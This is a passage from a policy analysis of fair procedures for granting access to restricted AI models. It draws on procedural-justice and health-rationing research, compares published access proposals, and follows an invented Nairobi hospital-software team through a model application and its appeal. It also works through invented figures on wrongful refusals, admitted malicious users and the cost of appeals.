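The best-known research on acceptance comes from outside health care. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought officials had treated them fairly were more likely to regard the authorities as legitimate, and this perception mattered more than whether they got the result they wanted. However, people who lose may call a procedure unfair because they lost, and a survey can't fully separate that reaction from their judgment of the procedure itself.

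Experiments can isolate the effect of a procedure because researchers decide who gets which one. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some could give it only afterwards, when it could not change the target, and some had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say.

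More recent work suggests that procedures have a smaller effect on acceptance. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports a series of experiments on public decisions in which people's willingness to accept a decision depended mostly on whether they liked the result. Fair procedures helped, but governments could gain little acceptance by changing them. A patient refused a cancer drug has far more at stake than most participants in such experiments, so the procedure may matter even less to the patient.

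Some research on health rationing has studied decision-makers' views. In *Fairness, accountability for reasonableness, and the views of priority setting decision-makers*, Martin, Giacomini and Singer (2002) noted that nobody had shown Daniels and Sabin's framework to be acceptable to the people who set priorities, especially in publicly funded systems, and set out to describe what they considered fair. *Fairness and accountability for reasonableness* later gathered the views of 184 decision-makers in Ontario, Norway and Uganda. Decision-makers' support matters because they have to run the procedure, but it doesn't show whether the patients they refuse accept the results.

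People may also disagree about which procedures are fair. *The ethical canary* warns that this can undermine a decision's legitimacy much as disagreement about the decision itself can. An AI company might think automated identity checks are fair because they treat everyone alike, while an applicant who fails one may think fairness requires a person to look at the file.

### When acceptance is misleading

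The main danger in relying on acceptance is that people can feel better about a procedure that gives them no influence, as the students who spoke too late did. A company could produce a similar effect by inviting comments from hospitals it had refused access and then ignoring them. If the hospitals complained less as a result, a bad rule might last longer than it would have under an openly arbitrary process.

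Sabik and Lie found that the public seemed to accept rationing in several countries, but they concede that people may have felt powerless to change it. Hospital workers in Mbarali kept quiet because they were afraid. A small software company that hopes to reapply to Anthropic for access might keep quiet for the same reason.

Daniels and Sabin ask for a real chance to change a decision, but outsiders may struggle to tell that from a pretence. According to *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments*, the Dutch body that advises on health coverage has adopted accountability for reasonableness, yet the results of price negotiations with drug companies stay secret. Patients therefore can't judge whether it was reasonable to refuse a drug. *Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes for UHC* also urges caution about judging a decision fair because an organisation followed recommended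 steps.

Protest is also a poor measure of a decision's quality. NICE's decisions in 2008 may have been a sound use of limited money, and the rule it adopted after the protests was harder to justify. An open process gives critics more to object to, so a company that publishes its reasons could face more complaints than a secretive rival even if it makes better decisions.

### What AI companies could learn

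The health studies are only indirect evidence about access to AI models. Applicants for AI access are often organisations. A hospital's security team, for example, mainly wants to find and fix flaws before someone attacks, and feeling respected won't make its systems safer. People who could suffer if a model leaked may never learn that anyone made a decision affecting them, so their acceptance is even harder to observe.

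REACT's results suggest that a procedure will change little unless the people running it can change the outcome. An AI company could run a prompt, courteous appeals process and still be unable to admit anyone if it had already filled every place. It could avoid the position of the managers in Kapiri Mposhi by holding some places back for successful appeals. If the US government controlled the list of partners, the company would also need a government official with the authority to add names.

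Companies can test what works more easily than the African districts can, because they handle many similar applications. A company that planned to start giving refused applicants a specific reason and a second reviewer could do so for a random half of them in the first month and for everyone in the second. It could then compare the two halves, and nobody would be worse off than under the old system.

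A trial of the new procedure would need to measure decisions and attitudes separately. Suppose the company refused 400 applicants in the first month and gave 200 of them the new procedure. If 50 of those later got access, compared with 20 of the others, the extra 30 could be genuine defenders who had been wrongly refused, or they could be impostors. An independent reviewer who didn't know which procedure each applicant had received could check the files to find out. An outside researcher could also ask all 400 how fair they thought the process was, and keep their answers confidential so that nobody had to worry about hurting their next application. If applicants rated the new procedure as fairer but no more genuine defenders got access, it would have made refusals easier to accept but no more accurate.

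## One application taken through a fair procedure

A company that wanted to test a fair procedure on its own applicants would first have to write one. Several proposals contain parts of such a procedure, but none includes a way for refused applicants to appeal.

### The main proposals

The oldest proposal, from well before Mythos, is *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024). It suggested that each AI company publish an access policy and summarise it in an Access Assessment Matrix. The rows are groups of users, such as governments or researchers, and the columns are types of access, such as a chat window or a download of the weights. Each cell rates the evidence that giving that group that type of access would be safe and beneficial. The company would promise to follow the policy and keep reviewing it. The paper's example matrix has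 no row for defenders such as hospitals, which would presumably have to qualify as trusted partners or wait until the public gets access.

The Aspen Digital essay, written by four Comcast employees, proposes what it calls Responsible Advanced Access. It recommends public answers to five questions: who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order they get access, who coordinates, and who sets the rules. Participants would have to keep the model secure and share what they learn, and would know in advance the consequences of misuse. The essay describes no consequences for a company that breaks its own eligibility rules.

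De Mooy asks the US government five questions: what makes a model subject to review, how long review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can object, and what the public will learn. Under De Mooy's proposal, if officials missed the deadline, the developer could release the model unless they invoked a specific legal power. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, explain their choice in writing, and let the developer appeal to another authority. De Mooy also wants public criteria for choosing early users. But only developers could appeal, so a hospital denied early access would know the criteria but have no way to challenge the decision.

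Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have an independent body sort AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. The body would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability, on autonomy, on the possible consequences in its area of use, and on its declared purpose and safety record. The highest rating sets the tier:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, purpose and safety)

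A model that rates 3 for capability and 1 for everything else therefore goes in the top tier, even if its developer offers it only for teaching. This stops developers from avoiding controls by describing a dangerous model as educational. But the formula classifies systems, and the paper contains little guidance on choosing between two applicants for the same system.

Others have called for a democratically accountable public body to set the criteria, so that no single company decides who gets the most advanced capabilities.

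| Proposal | Publicity | Relevance | Revision and appeals | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access Assessment Matrix | Summary of the company's policy; reports on major decisions | Risks and benefits by user group and type of access | Company reviews its policy; no individual appeal | Company's own promises |
| Responsible Advanced Access | Criteria and application process; no reasons for individual refusals | Public harm if the applicant is disrupted; ability to find important flaws | Access widens in phases; no appeal | Penalties for users who misuse access, none for companies |
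| De Mooy's five questions | Criteria, yearly statistics, written reasons for developers | Asks for criteria for early users but doesn't propose any | Time limits; appeal for developers only | Officials who fail to report must notify an inspector general or Congress |
| Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model | Criteria for each tier; no reasons for applicants | Mostly features of the system | New safety evidence can change a tier; no appeal or time limits | Independent body |
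| Democratic public body | Decisions justified against agreed criteria | Set by the body | None described | The body itself |

### A team in Nairobi

An invented applicant can show how the missing parts would work. Three people in Nairobi maintain free software that 60 hospitals and clinics use for patient records. One of them works for a hospital, and the other two write code in the evenings. They want to use a new restricted model to find flaws in their software before attackers get a similar tool.

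Under Anthropic's current rules, each of them could apply alone for the lowest tier, or they could apply as an organisation if they had a registration number. Before the October redesign, Anthropic's help page linked to an appeal form for people who thought the company had made a mistake, but Anthropic now advises them to reapply. OpenAI's programme might not be open to them, because it excludes some regions.

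A procedure that met all four conditions could have these steps and time limits:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the rule | Company, after inviting comments | Two weeks before the first outside user gets the model |
| Point out missing documents | Company | One day after the application arrives |
| Decide and give reasons | Company | Two days after the application is complete |
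| Reply to a refusal | Applicant | Seven days |
| Reconsider | Company | Two days after the reply |
| Decide the appeal | Outside reviewer | Five more days |
| Review the rule | Company, with the outside body | Every three months; the restriction lapses after six unless renewed with reasons |
| Publish statistics | Company and outside body, separately | Two weeks after the end of each quarter |

#### Rule and application

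The team first reads the rule, which lists four criteria: control of the software or permission to test it, the harm an attack could do, a realistic plan for repairs, and secure logins. The rule explicitly excludes nationality and past purchases. The company doesn't disclose how its reviewers spot forged documents.

Companies can state their requirements precisely. OpenAI's guide tells individuals which certification their physical security key needs and names two models that don't qualify, so an applicant can check a key before buying it. The Nairobi team needs equally clear instructions on how to prove that it controls its software.

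The team sends identity documents, letters from two hospitals and a record of past repairs. The next day, the company asks for proof that the three are allowed to publish new versions of the software. The day after that, the team sends a page from the project's website.

#### The decision

On the fourth day the company refuses to let the team prompt the model directly, but offers a service that scans the team's code. The letter gives two reasons. The reviewer couldn't confirm who controls the software, because the online account that holds the code is in the name of the university where the project began. The reviewer also thinks someone in Kenya might force the team to hand over its access.

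The second reason resembles one on the list of factors that Anthropic has since removed, and it could easily be used to refuse everyone from certain countries. The rule in this example therefore requires the reviewer to name a specific risk and a safeguard that would reduce it. The letter mentions laptop theft and suggests physical security keys.

Writing these letters takes time, but American health insurers already have to meet similar requirements. A rule from CMS (2024), the agency that runs Medicare, gives most of the insurers it covers 72 hours to decide urgent requests and seven days to decide others. Since January 2026 they have also had to give a specific reason for each refusal, partly so that doctors know what to change when they resubmit. The rule doesn't cover drugs.

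In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that OpenAI had refused him access without giving a reason, even though he had passed the identity check and Anthropic had approved him instantly. OpenAI's support staff replied that the process "does not support retries or appeals", though OpenAI now allows another attempt in some cases. The researcher guessed that he had been refused because he had accidentally applied to the separate programme for organisations. If he was right, a brief explanation from OpenAI would have let him fix the problem.

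If the company had secret evidence linking one of the three accounts to a criminal group, it could give the team a summary and show the rest only to the outside reviewer.

#### The appeal

The team replies on the sixth day. Three letters of recommendation would be easy to fake, so the reviewer instead picks a random phrase, as the company's standard instructions suggest, and the team publishes it in the software's official code within an hour. Only someone who controls the account or has broken into it could do that. The university also confirms by telephone that the three are the maintainers. They agree to use physical security keys.

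The company has two days to reconsider its decision. This early step can settle many cases with little effort, as the EU's system for social media disputes shows. Under the Digital Services Act, users can take a platform's decision to a certified outside body, and the platform pays. Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report that platforms reversed their own decisions at this stage in 35.8% of the cases that one such body, User Rights, completed. The rate was above half at one platform and about 2% at another. Two of the article's five authors work for User Rights and have an interest in the system's success, but they are frank about its failures.

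In the example, the company still objects, and the case goes to a reviewer at an outside body. On the twelfth day the reviewer grants the team direct access, on condition that it tests only its own code, uses three named accounts and keeps its security keys. The process has taken up 13% of a three-month head start, or 6% of one of six and a half months.

The reviewer's decision has to bind the company. Rulings under the EU system aren't binding, and Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled the disputed content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in around 13%.

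The outside reviewer also needs the company's evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions the dispute body made between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform hadn't supplied the content in dispute, so the centre ruled for the user without reviewing it. When the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Its decisions took 65 days on average, which would use up most of a three-month head start.

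When a company doesn't send its file on time, ruling for the applicant by default is reasonable if the worst result is that a bad post reappears. It would be reckless for a model that can hack into hospitals, because a late file would then give access to people nobody had checked. A daily fine would be a better penalty for lateness, and the applicant could keep the code-scanning service in the meantime.

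One appeals body could serve several companies, which would help applicants who don't know the differences between programmes. RUSI wants shared processes across the industry. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by someone who played a small part in designing Meta's Oversight Board, points out that the board can overrule Meta on content but hasn't attracted other companies. An AI company might refuse to join a rival's appeals body, so a law may be needed to make them all take part.

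#### Review and statistics

The company can also use the Nairobi case to improve the rule. If the first quarter's figures show that reviewers often refuse volunteer projects for lack of proof of control, and that most of these applicants win on appeal, the company should offer the random-phrase test at the start. The next team would get access on the fourth day, without an appeal.

The company would need to publish the number of applications, refusals, appeals and reversals, and how long each stage took, broken down by type of applicant and region. It should also publish how many approved accounts it closed for misuse, since people who see only wrongful refusals might conclude that vetting is useless. The outside body would publish its own count of appeals and their outcomes, which would make it harder for the company to leave out awkward cases.

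CMS requires insurers to publish such figures yearly, and De Mooy proposes yearly statistics for reviews of AI models. Yearly publication is too slow for access decisions, because a six-month restriction could begin and end before any figures were published.

### How the mistakes add up

The Nairobi team was honest, but some people who appeal won't be. The following invented figures show how the two kinds of mistake compare.

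In one year, 10,000 people and organisations apply, and 20 of them are malicious. The first reviewers refuse 10% of the honest applicants and 90% of the malicious ones. They therefore refuse 998 honest applicants and 18 malicious ones, so 98% of their 1,016 refusals are mistaken.

These reviewers judge nine in ten applicants of each kind correctly. They still make so many mistaken refusals because there are 499 honest applicants for every malicious one. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that someone is malicious, and a company shouldn't treat the people it refuses as suspects.

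The refusals could still be justified. Admitting everyone the company refused would let in about 55 honest users for each malicious one (998 ÷ 18). If one malicious user does more harm than 55 wrongful refusals, refusing the whole group is better than admitting it.

An appeal instead lets the company separate the honest applicants in the refused group from the malicious ones. If every refused applicant appeals, and the second reviewer clears 80% of the honest ones and 10% of the malicious ones, the company admits about 798 honest users and 1.8 malicious ones on average. Appeals are then worthwhile unless admitting one malicious applicant is worse than wrongly refusing about 444 honest ones (798.4 ÷ 1.8).

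In reality, most people wouldn't appeal. KFF found that 11.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals were appealed in 2024, so the table also includes results for a 12% appeal rate.

| Who appeals | Honest users admitted | Malicious users admitted | Honest users per malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone refused | 798 | 1.8 | 444 |
| 12% of each group | 96 | 0.2 | 444 |
| 12% of the honest, all of the malicious | 96 | 1.8 | 53 |

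If both groups appeal equally rarely, the balance of good and harm per appeal stays the same, but about 902 honest applicants remain shut out. The third row is more worrying and may be more realistic, because a volunteer may give up after a refusal, while a criminal who wants the model will keep trying. Appeals would then separate the two groups no better than letting in everyone who had been refused. Companies should therefore make appeals easy for honest people, for example by letting them reply to the refusal email.

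The results also depend on how many applicants are malicious. If 200 of the 10,000 were malicious instead of 20, with the other rates unchanged, the break-even figure when everyone appeals would fall from 444 to about 44. Giving reasons might also teach impostors how to pass. If 30% of the original 20 succeeded on appeal instead of 10%, the figure would be 148. The assumption that reviewers would clear 80% of honest applicants may also be too generous, because people who choose to appeal tend to have stronger cases than those who don't.

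It isn't obvious whether a malicious user costs more or less than these figures. If a wrongful refusal costs €10,000 on average, appeals are worthwhile in the first row as long as a malicious user does less than about €4.4 million of damage on average. A serious attack on a hospital group could cost more than that. But if monitoring catches nine in ten malicious users before they do any harm, those it misses would have to do more than €44 million of damage each, on average, before appeals stopped being worthwhile.

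### When one mistake could be a catastrophe

The balance changes when the model could help someone cause a disaster. Before any appeals, the reviewers in the example admit 8,982 honest applicants and two malicious ones, or 4,491 honest users for each malicious one. If one malicious user would do more harm than 4,491 wrongful refusals, even the initial approvals do more harm than good. A malicious user might well do that much harm with a model that could help someone start a deadly pandemic.

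Instead of abolishing appeals, the company could make them stricter. If two outside reviewers each had to approve an appeal, and their mistakes were independent, together they would clear 64% of honest applicants (80% of 80%) and 1% of malicious ones. If everyone appealed, about 639 honest users and 0.18 malicious ones would get in. The break-even figure would rise from 444 to about 3,550, and about 160 more honest people would stay out. In practice the reviewers' mistakes wouldn't be fully independent, because a good forgery could fool both, so each reviewer should check different evidence.

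The United States vets each person before allowing them to work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the laboratories, had 8,902 active security risk assessments and denied access to 18 people. The ratio of denials to active assessments is close to the proportion of malicious applicants in the example, but it doesn't measure how many people meant harm. Some of the 18 may have been harmless, some people who meant harm may have been approved, and people who expected to fail may not have applied. The program also carried out 196 inspections that year. People barred under this system can appeal, so a strict rule doesn't require decisions to be secret or final.

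Vetting may not be enough for every danger. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* argues that detection helps only if someone can intervene in time. The authorities have a chance to stop an attacker who has to order unusual materials and work for weeks, but closing the account may come too late if the attacker needs only ordinary equipment and a few hours. When a capability makes such a quick attack possible, a company could reasonably limit direct access to a few people working under supervision, even though this would turn away many honest applicants who could prove who they were. The company should still tell them why, and a restriction on help with pathogens shouldn't stop the Nairobi team from checking its own software.

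### Costs and who should pay

Fees at the EU's dispute bodies give a rough idea of what outside appeals would cost. ADR Center's *Service Fees* lists a fee of €500 for a simple case that takes up to two hours, and up to €1,500 for a complex one. The platform pays the fee even if it ignores the case, and users pay nothing. A platform that reverses its decision early pays only €250, which gives it a small reason to settle weak cases.

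At €500 each, appeals in the example would cost about €61,000 a year if 12% of refused applicants appealed and €508,000 if all of them did. Rechecking a random sample of 20 refusals and 20 approvals each month would add €240,000, for a total of between €301,000 and €748,000, or about €30 to €75 per application. Security cases may take longer than disputes about posts. If each appeal cost €1,500 and all 1,016 refused applicants appealed, the appeals would cost about €1.5 million.

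The company could also send every refusal to a second reviewer automatically. Compared with reviewing only the 12% of refusals that are appealed, this would cost about €447,000 more and admit about 703 more honest users (€636 each) and about 1.6 more malicious ones. For cybersecurity this seems reasonable if monitoring works well, but for a catastrophic capability the extra malicious users would matter far more than the money.

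The AI company should pay for the appeals, because it earns money from the model and can reduce the bill by making fewer mistakes. Charging applicants would discourage the people appeals are meant to help. A team of volunteers might not risk €500 on an appeal, while a criminal gang probably would.

A body funded by fees from the companies it judges needs protection from their influence. *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025) describes how Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, assessed one such body. The centre's initial funding came from a trust that Meta had established, and its first directors were also trustees. The regulator checked that Meta had no control over cases, that fees didn't exceed costs, and that reviewers' pay didn't depend on how many cases they handled or who won. Three new directors with no ties to social media companies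 later joined the board. An AI appeals body could follow the same rules, with a public regulator assigning its reviewers to cases.

Governments should pay for that regulator, and for some of the work that access creates. Aspen Digital notes that finding flaws faster raises infrastructure operators' costs in the short term, and that governments have sometimes funded large-scale repairs. If the model finds 200 flaws in the Nairobi team's software and each takes a day to fix, the two evening volunteers and their colleague have 200 days of work. A grant for a full-time engineer could protect the 60 hospitals and clinics better than a faster appeal would.
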